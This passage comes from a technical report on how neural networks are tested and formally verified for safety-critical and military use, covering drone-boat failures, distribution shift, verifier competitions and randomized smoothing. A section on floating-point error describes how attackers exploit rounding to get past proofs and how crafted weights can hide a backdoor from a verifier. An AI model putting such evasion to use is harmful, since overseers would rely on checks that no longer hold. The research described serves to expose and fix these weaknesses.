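Performance also depends on the people using the system. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes an officer on a test in which the AI alone reached 44%, human analysts reached about 85%, and analysts using the AI's cues on where to look exceeded 95%. None of these accounts gives the number of images or the mix of weather and terrain, so the figures can't be combined into a failure rate for a new theater.

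### Boats that stopped

In May 2025 the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when they rejected their inputs and idled. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number of idled boats at "over a dozen". The boats relied on Lattice, autonomy software made by the defense company Anduril, and crews towed them to shore until 9 a.m. the next day. The Wall Street Journal first reported the incident that November after seeing a Navy follow-up report. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* reproduces an excerpt in which four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

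The public accounts don't attribute this case to a learned component, although people cite it as a failure of AI. They also don't report what the Navy had tested before or what was different that day. The boats may have rejected commands because of a configuration or communication fault, and their designers may have intended them to idle in that situation. The incident is good evidence that a complete system can fail in ways that a test of its networks would miss, but it is weak evidence about distribution shift.

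In a separate accident that June, an operator mistakenly sent a command that unlocked a boat's autonomy mode while a support vessel was towing it, according to an excerpt from Manson's book in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). The software, made by another company, L3Harris, required the boat to stay 80 meters away from every other object. The boat sped off while still tied to the support vessel, which capsized and threw its captain into the water. Presumably nobody had considered a towline when writing the rule, so the handwritten software met a condition its rules didn't account for.

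The best-sourced of the three is a July 2025 collision during a test off California. One boat stalled, and another struck it and vaulted over its deck while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. Jeans, writing for Reuters, drew on videos and a dozen people familiar with the program, but even this report doesn't give the number of successful trials.

### ImageNet, built a second time

The best-known controlled comparison of performance on old and new test data used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories such as "goldfish" and "school bus". For about a decade, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same 50,000 held-out photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, using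 the same photo-sharing site, a similar time period and paid workers who judged whether each photograph fit its category.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. The newest networks lost slightly less than AlexNet, though they should have lost the most if years of tuning on the same 50,000 images had inflated the old scores.

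The more likely explanation was how the researchers chose the photographs. They recorded the share of workers who had accepted each photograph for its category. In the version with the 11-to-14-point drop, they matched the distribution of these shares to that of the original test set. When they kept only photographs that at least 70% of workers had accepted, the average drop was about 3 points. With the photographs that workers accepted most often, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that noise in the measured shares had made the matched set harder than intended. After they corrected for this noise, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points of average drop remained unexplained.

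A test planner would not list "share of workers who accept the photograph" among the factors to vary. Two teams could both describe their data as "daytime taxiway images, clear weather" while their datasets differ in some equally obscure way that changes the result by ten points.

### Ten shifts from practice

Koh, Sagawa, Marklund and colleagues (2021) chose larger changes, such as those that occur when an organization starts using a model somewhere new. For each of the ten data sets in their collection, *WILDS*, they compared a model's score on the changed data with its score on test data that resembled the training data.

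| Task | What changed | Score without the change | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting tumors in tissue images | A new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Naming animals in automatic camera photos | New camera locations | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Classifying land use from satellite photos | Later years, worst world region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Finding wheat heads in field photos | New sites | 63.3% | 49.6% |

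The animal score is an average over species, on a scale of 0 to 100, that accounts for both missed animals and wrong names. The tumor network was trained on images from three hospitals and tested on images from a fifth hospital, which stained and scanned its tissue differently. Its accuracy on the test images also varied when it was retrained from different random starts, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

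Better training has since closed some of these gaps. Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, started from networks already trained on very large image collections and raised accuracy at the new hospital to about 96%. On the satellite photos they reached only about 50% in the worst region. However, the new hospital is no longer an untested condition, because its images are public and researchers have spent years choosing methods that work on them. The 96% therefore doesn't establish the accuracy at a sixth hospital.

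### Accuracy on the line

The ImageNet networks kept roughly the same order on the new photographs, and other shifts have produced the same pattern. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) named it in *Accuracy on the Line*. They plotted each model as a point, with its accuracy on familiar data on one axis and its accuracy after the shift on the other. For many shifts, hundreds of models of very different designs fell close to a single straight line. (The axes use a probit scale, which stretches distances near 0% and 100%.)

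The line can predict a network's score on new images from its score on old ones. ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the old ImageNet images. A line drawn through the points for AlexNet and the best network on the rebuilt test predicts 66.7% on the new images, and the measured score was 67.0%. If testers kept their labeled night images secret but published the scores of several older networks, a defense team could estimate a new network's night score from its daytime score in the same way. If the line holds, the network that does best by day will probably also do best at night, so the team could use daytime scores to decide which network to buy.

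Fitting the line requires labeled data from the new condition, in order to score several models there. A line fitted for night rain can therefore help estimate how a new model will perform in night rain, but not how any model will perform in snow.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate accuracy under new conditions without labels from those conditions. They measured how often pairs of networks give the same answer, which requires only images. When networks' accuracy under new conditions is linearly related to their accuracy under the tested ones, their agreement tends to follow nearly the same line. A team can then estimate accuracy at a new airfield from unlabeled photographs taken there. This is an observed regularity, not a theorem, and the team still needs photographs of the new condition.

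The line also fails in several known ways. For example, it can mispredict the accuracy of models trained on different data. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP and an ordinary ImageNet network both scored 76.2% on the original test. On the rebuilt test, CLIP scored 70.1% and the ordinary network 64.3%. On ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds, CLIP scored 72.3% and the ordinary network 32.6%. A line fitted to ordinary networks would have badly underestimated CLIP's accuracy outside the original test.

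Models fail more dangerously when they rely on a clue that exists only in the familiar data. Suppose most tanks in a training set stand on sand. A network that uses only the tank's outline might score 80% in the desert and 75% in the jungle, while one that also uses the sand might score 88% and 40% (invented figures). Choosing by the desert score would then pick the worse network for the jungle. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports real cases of this reversal, including on the tumor images.

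Averages can hide such reversals. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues examined standard test sets on which models that are more accurate on familiar data also tend to be more accurate on shifted data. They deliberately searched for coherent subsets in which this trend reverses, and found some that contained more than half of the shifted images. The result doesn't show how common such subsets are in practice, but it shows that the trend can hold across new conditions overall and still reverse in some of them.

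### What larger models have changed

Networks trained on billions of web images have narrowed the old gaps. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that Meta's largest model of that name scores 85.4% on the original ImageNet test and 80.2% on the rebuilt one, a gap of 5.2 points, compared with 10.7 for the best network of 2019. The model also scores 88.2% on ObjectNet, so a change of camera angle no longer always makes image classifiers fail badly, at least on everyday objects.

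It is less clear how much of this robustness is extrapolation, because a web-scale training set contains many odd angles, drawings and snowy scenes. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested this by training CLIP models on web images from which they had removed drawings and other artistic renditions. These models did considerably worse on renditions than models trained on the full mixture. Much of the apparent robustness therefore came from having seen similar images, and larger data sets help mainly by including conditions that would otherwise be new.

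Military images benefit less from this. Defense One pointed out in its article on the Simpson case that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are harder to collect from every angle than pictures of pedestrians and streetlights. Developers increasingly fill the gap with synthetic images, but success on artificial changes is a poor guide to success on natural ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) scored 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Models that did better on artificial distortions such as added noise or blur often did little or no better on photographs that differed in natural ways.

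### From known gaps to the next one

A team that has measured a gap knows how large it is for that model and that change, but predicting the next gap from past ones requires further assumptions. If ten past gaps and the next one were exchangeable and measured on one scale, the chance that the next would be the largest of the eleven would be one in eleven, or about 9%. The ten WILDS data sets don't meet those conditions. They use different scores, and Koh and colleagues selected data sets in which the shift hurt performance, leaving out several shifts that they list as causing little or no drop. The average gap in the collection probably overstates the effect of an ordinary change of place, but it doesn't limit how large the effect of an extraordinary one could be.

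The taxiing network has the same problem on a smaller scale. A team could measure exactly how much the plane's shadow reduces the network's accuracy and learn nothing about its accuracy at the runway crossing where the markings disappear.

Field records are selected even more heavily. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), an AI incident database entry with a machine-written summary, lists drone crashes, electronic warfare, loss of control of boats and a fire, but omits the number of successful flights and launches. Four accidents would be a 10% failure rate in 40 launches but 0.1% in 4,000. Anduril's chief executive Brian Schimpf told Semafor that such stories are what happens "when you disrupt an industry". He has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody outside the company can check whether its record is unusually bad without the number of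 uneventful uses.

Secrecy has the opposite effect. Kraus notes that Project Maven has long been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests, and he wonders whether Manson sometimes received a curated view. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the Army developed the system, omits details of its use because the system is operational. Successes may also reflect selection before fielding. According to The Economist's review, developers narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for Ukraine. A reader therefore can't tell whether the published cases make military AI look better or worse than it is.

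The annual reports of the Pentagon's operational testing office used to be a partial remedy, because they covered major programs whether their tests had gone well or badly, so readers could compare failures with successes. In 2026 the office, already much smaller after staff cuts, removed all its public reports from its website, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth in August to demand an explanation. The department also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has made no statement about where they stand, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026).

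## Proofs that hold for every input in a stated set

Test results describe only the inputs that somebody tried, while formal verification can cover every input in a stated set. A program called a verifier takes the trained network with all its weights, the input set and the specification, and searches the set for an input that violates the specification. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved that the network meets the specification on the whole set. If it finds one, engineers can run this counterexample through the network to confirm the failure. The verifier may also run out of time without reaching either result.

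### A network small enough to verify by hand

Many networks alternate between linear steps, which multiply values by weights and add them up, and ReLUs (rectified linear units), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Without the ReLUs, the whole network would be one linear formula, and finding its largest value over a range of inputs would be easy.

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and the output

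ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

The specification is that the output never exceeds 2.5.

Interval bounds, the method that needs the least computation, computes the lowest and highest possible values at each step. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 2, and the sum is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification. The sum could reach 4 only if both units output 2 at once, which would require x2 to be 1 for the first unit and −1 for the second.

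The triangle relaxation keeps track of the fact that both units share the same inputs. The graph of a ReLU is flat at zero for negative inputs and then rises with slope 1. Over the range from −2 to 2, a straight line joining the two ends of the graph never falls below it. (The line and the graph enclose a triangle.) The line's height is half the unit's input plus 1. Putting the line in place of each ReLU gives an upper bound on the output:

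(x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2

The x2 terms cancel, and x1 is at most 1, so the output is at most 3. This bound is tighter than 4 but still above 2.5. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, for example, each unit outputs 1, but the line gives an upper bound of 1.5.

The verifier removes this slack by splitting the problem into cases. Assuming that a unit's input is negative, or that it is positive, makes the unit exactly linear, so it needs no line. Suppose the verifier splits on the first unit. If x1 + x2 is negative, the first unit outputs 0, the line for the second unit gives at most 2, and this case is finished. If x1 + x2 is positive, the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits this case again on the second unit.

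| Case | First unit outputs | Second unit outputs | Upper bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 at most 0 | 0 | at most (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 |
| x1 + x2 at least 0, x1 − x2 at most 0 | x1 + x2 | 0 | 2 |
| x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both at least 0 | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | 2 |

Every permitted input falls into one of the three cases, so the output never exceeds 2 and the specification holds. The bound is exact because x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 give an output of 2. That input would be a counterexample to a specification of "at most 1.8".

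A large network needs the same steps for thousands or millions of units. Units whose bounds already lie entirely on one side of zero are linear and need little computation. The rest may need splitting, and each split can double the number of cases.

### Collision avoidance for drones

The first networks of practical interest to go through this process came from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern that certified aircraft computers could not hold it. Engineers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers that describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible advisories, which tell the aircraft to continue ("clear of conflict") or to turn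 weakly or strongly to the left or right.

The previous certification method had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Reluplex* that no number of simulations can rule out a bad advisory somewhere between the simulated encounters. At the time, verifiers could handle networks with about 10 to 20 hidden units. Splitting on all 300 ReLUs of one ACAS Xu network would produce up to 2^300 cases. The team also proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, by showing how to turn any instance of a known hard logic problem into a question about a ReLU network. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve all of those instances quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

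Typical cases may be easier than the worst case, however. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily lets a ReLU's input and output disagree, then repairs the disagreement, and splits the unit into cases only if five repairs fail to settle it. Often, after Reluplex had split about a tenth of the units, tighter bounds settled all the others.

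Reluplex checked ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and some on a single one, for 171 checks. It proved 130, found counterexamples for 36 and ran out of time on 5. For example, it proved that in two kinds of encounter with another aircraft directly ahead, none of the 42 networks checked ever outputs "clear of conflict". One property took about four and a half days of computing.

Thirty-five of the counterexamples violated the rule that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score for a distant and much slower aircraft. The team then decided that the rule was at fault and the behavior was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the other aircraft is far away. The remaining counterexample exposed a real disagreement between a network and the lookup table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. A verifier can't distinguish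 a faulty rule from a faulty network, because it checks only whether the network satisfies the rule as written.

### Bound propagation with branching

Later verifiers do most of their computation without the simplex method. They carry linear formulas through the network (bound propagation), as the triangle relaxation did to get x1 + 2, and split into cases (branching) only where the resulting bound is too loose. The leading program of this kind is α,β-CROWN. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its developers' description.

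The two Greek letters stand for two improvements. Bounding the output sometimes requires a line below a ReLU as well as one above it, for instance when a later weight is negative. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid, and the program adjusts these slopes, the α values, until the final bound is as tight as it can make it. The β values add the assumption behind each case, such as "x1 + x2 is at least 0", to the formula, so that the bound for a case accounts for the inputs the case excludes. Both calculations mostly use the same matrix arithmetic as running the network, so a graphics processor can work on many cases at once.

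Verification has become much faster. In 2026 the competition included 186 ACAS Xu checks with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three programs decided all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of the checks.

### What the 2026 competition measured

VNN-COMP, a competition for programs that verify neural networks, has taken place every year since 2020. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, a summary of the DARPA program, lists a neural-network verification competition among the program's community activities. The 2026 edition of VNN-COMP gave thirteen programs the same 3,373 problems in its main track and ran them on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150. α,β-CROWN came first, deciding 3,164 problems (94%), 1,982 of them by proof.

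| Networks | Adjustable weights | Property | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advisories over ranges of five inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Taxiing controller joined to an image generator | 203,000 | Output stays close to a linear formula | 60 of 60 |
| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | Same label when one, several or all pixel values change slightly | 18 of 18 |
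| Classifier for 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | Same label when all pixel values change slightly | 177 of 200 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label when all pixel values change by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Six classifiers trained to be easier to verify | not stated | Same label when all pixel values change by up to 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 | 38 of 60 |

Network size alone doesn't determine whether a proof succeeds. VGG-16, the largest network, has about 2,000 times as many weights as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. A small enough change to the input leaves most ReLUs on the same side of zero, so few need splitting. Transformers, the design behind large language models, are harder because they also multiply together values that depend on the input, and a few straight lines don't enclose such a product tightly.

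The second row is closest to the taxiing aircraft example. Its problems join the small taxiing network to its image generator, so each input consists of only four numbers. Nine programs decided all 60 problems.

The percentages depend on how difficult the organizers and proposers made the problems. For the transformers, the proposers removed images for which a simple method could already find a proof and images for which an attack program found a counterexample. The 61.5% solve rate therefore isn't the share of ordinary photographs for which a proof is possible. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 problem sets, including the transformer one.

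Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any rival. Its method may be better, or some of the proofs may be wrong. The proposers of this problem set removed nearly all images with counterexamples, and they warn that the set may therefore not reveal a faulty verifier. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets.

### Proofs about one image and its neighbors

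Most of the image problems in the competition concern local robustness. Given a photograph and a small number ε, the specification requires the network to give the same answer for every image in which each pixel value differs from the original by at most ε. Researchers call this set of images a ball around the photograph, although it is a box under this measure of distance. A proof of the specification is called a local robustness certificate. The taxiing network outputs numbers instead of labels, so the corresponding specification would limit the change in its offset estimate to, say, half a meter.

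With ε at two of the 256 brightness levels, each of the 216,000 values in a taxiing photograph can take five settings, so a proof for the whole ball covers up to 5^216,000 images. That number has about 151,000 digits, and no test could check nearly that many images. The ball is still a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^520,000 possible photographs, and every image in it looks practically identical to the original.

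Proof time rises quickly with ε. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues needed 6 seconds to prove robustness at a radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this lowers its accuracy. Ordinary networks correctly label well over 90% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One classifier in the competition report, trained for easier proofs, labels 83.5% correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% of the photographs keep their correct label when each pixel value changes by up to two levels in 255. A similar network trained for changes of up to eight levels labels 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% of the photographs provably keep their correct label under those changes.

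A certificate shows only that a model's answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong. Proving the answer right also requires someone who knows the correct label. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses certificates to measure how large a ball around a misleading image contains only inputs that the model gets wrong.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a similar certificate without analyzing the network's internals. It adds random noise to the photograph many times, runs any chosen classifier on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. The noise shifts each value by a random amount drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The certificate applies to this majority vote, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the original network used alone.

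Suppose the most common answer has probability pA under the noise and the runner-up has probability pB. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the vote cannot change for any image within the radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. When only pA is available, the formula simplifies to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA), because the runner-up's probability can be at most 1 − pA. Moving the photograph by a distance R moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by R/σ standard deviations. As long as that move is smaller than Φ⁻¹(pA), even the least favorable classifier still gives the winning answer on more than half of the cloud.

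Distance here is instead the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. The set is therefore a ball in the usual geometric sense.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so the procedure estimates it. It uses a small first sample of noisy copies to pick the likely winner, and a second, larger sample to bound that answer's probability from below. By the zero-failure rule for test runs, if all 299 copies in the second sample give that answer, pA is at least 99% at a 95% confidence level. With σ = 0.5, the radius is then 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Using ten times as many copies, again with no disagreement, raises the bound on pA to 99.9% but the radius to only about 1.55.

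The certificate thus has a confidence level, unlike a verifier's proof. A team that certified 1,000 photographs at 95% should expect up to about 50 wrong certificates. Raising the level to 99.9% takes fairly little extra computation, since 688 agreeing copies then give the same 99% bound. But an aircraft that used the vote would have to run its network hundreds of times for each picture.

More noise gives a larger certified radius but makes the copies harder to recognize. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. At the time, no other method for making a classifier certifiably robust had worked on ImageNet.

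### Rain, glare and the size of the ball

A radius of 0.5 would let one value in a taxiing photograph change by 127 levels, or all 216,000 values change by about a quarter of a level each. Raising every value by a single level, which no person would notice, gives a distance of 1.8. Camera noise alone would probably put a second photograph, taken from the same spot a moment later, outside the ball.

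Weather can change an image by much more than these certificates cover. If sun glare or a drop of water on the lens brightens a patch of 20 by 20 pixels by 100 levels, the change affects only about half a percent of the image but moves it a distance of 13.6, which is 27 times the radius of 0.5. It also exceeds the limit of eight levels per value in the other kind of certificate, as would thinning clouds that brightened the whole image by ten levels.

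Enlarging the ball doesn't solve this. Even if the network gives the same answer on all 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing certifies a radius of about 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence. Covering the glare patch would take a σ of about 3.6, which is several times the whole range from black to white, and noise that large would hide the picture. A box that allows changes of 100 levels makes the specification itself false. If the centerline is 80 levels brighter than the pavement, the box contains an image with the line erased and redrawn a meter to the left. That image has a different correct answer, so a network that gave the same answer throughout the box would be wrong.

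A ball of small perturbations around an input is a poor model of weather, because it includes any pattern of small changes, most of which look like static, and excludes the large, orderly changes that rain makes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on smoothing with other kinds of noise, which certifies regions that extend further in some directions than in others, but someone still has to know which directions matter. One VNN-COMP problem set replaces arbitrary pixel changes with camera movement in a model of a room. α,β-CROWN decided 99 of its 100 problems, but the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimeter or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, which is presumably less than a camera on the wing of a taxiing aircraft shakes.

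Each of these certificates also covers only a ball around one photograph, and the next picture the camera takes won't lie in any ball certified in advance. Engineers could instead compute a certificate for each new picture during use. That would protect against somebody who had altered the picture slightly, but it wouldn't show that the estimate was right.

### When rounding breaks a proof

The proofs so far apply to a network that calculates exactly, but real computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216, so adding 1 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same weights produce slightly different outputs on different machines. The verifier usually rounds too. Katz and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that rounding kept Reluplex from guaranteeing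 correct results, although it monitored the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit this gap. They started with a photograph for which a verifier called MIPVerify had proved robustness, and darkened it until the proof only just succeeded. They then used the verifier to find the image in the ball that came closest to changing the answer, and randomly changed its pixels by less than a millionth of the brightness range until the real network misclassified an image that the proof had ruled out. They found such images for each of the five ways of running the network that they tested.

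Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, constructed networks whose weights make rounding errors large, so that the robustness a verifier computes differs radically from the robustness of the running network. They could also use this method to hide a backdoor, a trigger that changes the network's behavior, from the verifier entirely.

The two attacks matter in different situations. Jia and Rinard's images lie within about a ten-millionth of the point where the answer changes. A proof with a wider margin, such as the bound of 2 against a limit of 2.5 in the small example, is very unlikely to fail because of accidental rounding errors. But a buyer who accepts a supplier's network because a verifier approved it can't rely on that margin, since the supplier could have chosen weights that make the rounding errors large. Jia and Rinard argue that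 patches and parameter tuning can't fix this.

Their remedy is for the verifier to model the deployed program's rounding, either exactly or by widening every bound enough to cover it. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, widens its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor. Quantized networks are another option, since they compute with whole numbers and so avoid floating-point error. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is a recent example of work on the problem. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that even a bound that is correct for exact arithmetic may not hold for what a deployed network computes.

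Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. In 2026 eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One early prototype did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute mistake in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which ranked fourth, did so 94 times, and α,β-CROWN did so once. Vibecheck, which ranked second, had no such failures, although its developers built it in two months, mostly by instructing an AI coding assistant.

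A verifier's error is usually discovered only when another program finds a counterexample, so this evidence that verifiers are correct comes from testing. To make the tests harder, the competition's organizers include problems with known answers and problems in which they have hidden counterexamples. A more thorough fix is for each verifier to write out its proof step by step, so that a much simpler program can check it. Ladner and colleagues list this as a long-term goal for the competition, which doesn't yet require it.

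### Inside and outside the set

If the arithmetic is sound, a proof holds however often each input in its range occurs. By contrast, the squadron's test bound rose after the move to a base with more night rain. If an ACAS Xu property holds over a whole range of distances, angles and speeds, it holds whether head-on encounters make up 1% of flights or 90%. It also holds when an opponent who knows the network chooses the worst input in the range, a case that a failure rate from randomly drawn trials doesn't cover.

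How useful these proofs are depends on whether engineers can define the operating envelope as an input set. They can do so for at least the ACAS Xu network itself, because its inputs are five physical quantities with known limits. For a camera, they can define the set of images within a given distance of a photograph, but not the whole envelope.

The proof gives no information about inputs outside the set, even those just beyond its edge. In the small example, x1 = 1.3 and x2 = 0 give an output of 2.6, above the limit of 2.5. Suppose training had also left a third unit in that network, 100 × ReLU(x1 − 1). This unit outputs zero for every permitted input, so the proof that the output never exceeds 2.5 for those inputs still holds. But at x1 = 1.5 and x2 = 0, the output is 53.

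## From the proven network to the real environment

To prove that the aircraft stays near the centerline, a verifier has to analyze the whole closed loop, not only the network. Engineers can give the verifier the exact network and controller that will run. But they have to describe the aircraft with equations of motion, and the camera with a rule that gives every picture it could take from a given position in any permitted weather.

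Simple equations of motion are easy to write down, but *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established method for mathematically modeling the range of real-world images a camera might capture. Researchers have therefore used substitutes for the camera, and their results apply to those substitutes.

### Searching a simulator for failures

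Fremont and colleagues used the flight simulator X-Plane to generate the images and simulate the aircraft's motion. They could sample test conditions at random or use a search program that shifts its sampling toward conditions with low scores. Each run's score measures how far the plane stayed within the required limit or strayed beyond it. If the limit is 1.5 meters and the plane strays to 4 meters, the score is −2.5. On one retrained network, after about 1,200 runs, the program was placing 79% of its starts between 1,400 and 1,600 meters down the runway, compared with 10% in the original sampling scheme. That range includes the runway crossing where the markings disappear, though nobody had given the program its location.

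The team then replaced Boeing's training images with the same number of new ones from the simulator.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Drawn at random from the test recipe | 82% | 3.9% |
| Spread evenly over the test recipe | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

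Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. The last network rarely left the pavement at the crossing, but it still typically strayed several meters from the line there, and it did worse than the second and third networks on the rest of the runway. When the team enlarged the second network's training set by 20% with pictures of the crossing and trained it further, its success rate fell to 73%, while adding 20% more ordinary pictures instead raised it to 85%. The team called a 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system", although TaxiNet was only a prototype.

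The new training images and the new tests both came from X-Plane and varied the same six quantities, so the improvement from 55% to 86% was measured only under simulated conditions like those used in training. Of the three main studies of the taxiing loop, only this one has a clear defense sponsor, DARPA, which funded part of it through Assured Autonomy and another program.

### A second network in place of the camera

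Katz and colleagues, funded by NASA and the National Science Foundation, wanted a proof, so they needed a substitute small enough for a verifier. They trained a generator to draw a picture from the plane's offset, its heading and two extra numbers, using 10,000 small X-Plane pictures from random positions on a 200-meter stretch of runway. Most verifiers couldn't handle the generator's design, so they trained a simpler network to imitate it and joined that network to the taxiing network.

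The aircraft model has two equations. At 5 meters per second, the offset changes by 5 × sin(heading error) meters each second. With 5 meters between the front and back wheels, the heading changes each second by about the steering angle. The controller sets the steering angle in degrees to −0.74 times the estimated offset in meters, minus 0.44 times the estimated heading error in degrees. An error of 1 meter in the network's offset estimate changes the steering angle by about three quarters of a degree.

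The proof divides all combinations of offset and heading into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier computes the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated picture could cause. For example, suppose a cell covers offsets from 2.0 to 2.2 meters and headings from 1.0 to 1.5 degrees away from the line, and the steering angle lies between −1.2 and −2.9 degrees (invented figures). One second later, the offset is between 2.09 and 2.33 meters and the heading between −1.9 and 0.3 degrees. That region touches ten cells of this size. The program marks all ten as reachable and repeats the step from each. If it never marks a cell beyond the runway's edge, the plane can't leave the runway from that starting cell. If it marks one, the result is inconclusive, because the marked region also includes positions that no real plane would reach.

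Most starting cells on the runway passed. In the inconclusive ones, the plane starts near the edge and points away from the line, so it probably has no time to turn back.

The result depends heavily on which pictures the generator can make. After a first round of verification, the team found that extreme settings of the two extra numbers often produced flawed pictures, so they limited both to between −0.8 and 0.8. This was reasonable, but it shrank the set of pictures the proof covers. They left other weather and times of day to future work. The two equations also leave out wind, skidding on wet pavement and changes in speed.

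To measure how well the generator covers the pictures it should, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training picture to the nearest generated one. A distance of 1 equals changing one pixel from white to black. The worst match had an edge line at a slightly wrong angle. But the check used only pictures the generator had learned from, so it doesn't show how close the generator would come to new ones.

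### A table of error rates in place of the network

Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced both the camera and the network with a table of error rates. To build it, they sorted the plane's offset into five zones (center, left, far left, right, far right) and its heading into three, then counted on Boeing's 11,108 images how often the network put the plane in the wrong zone.

| True heading | Network reads straight | Network reads left | Network reads right |
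|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

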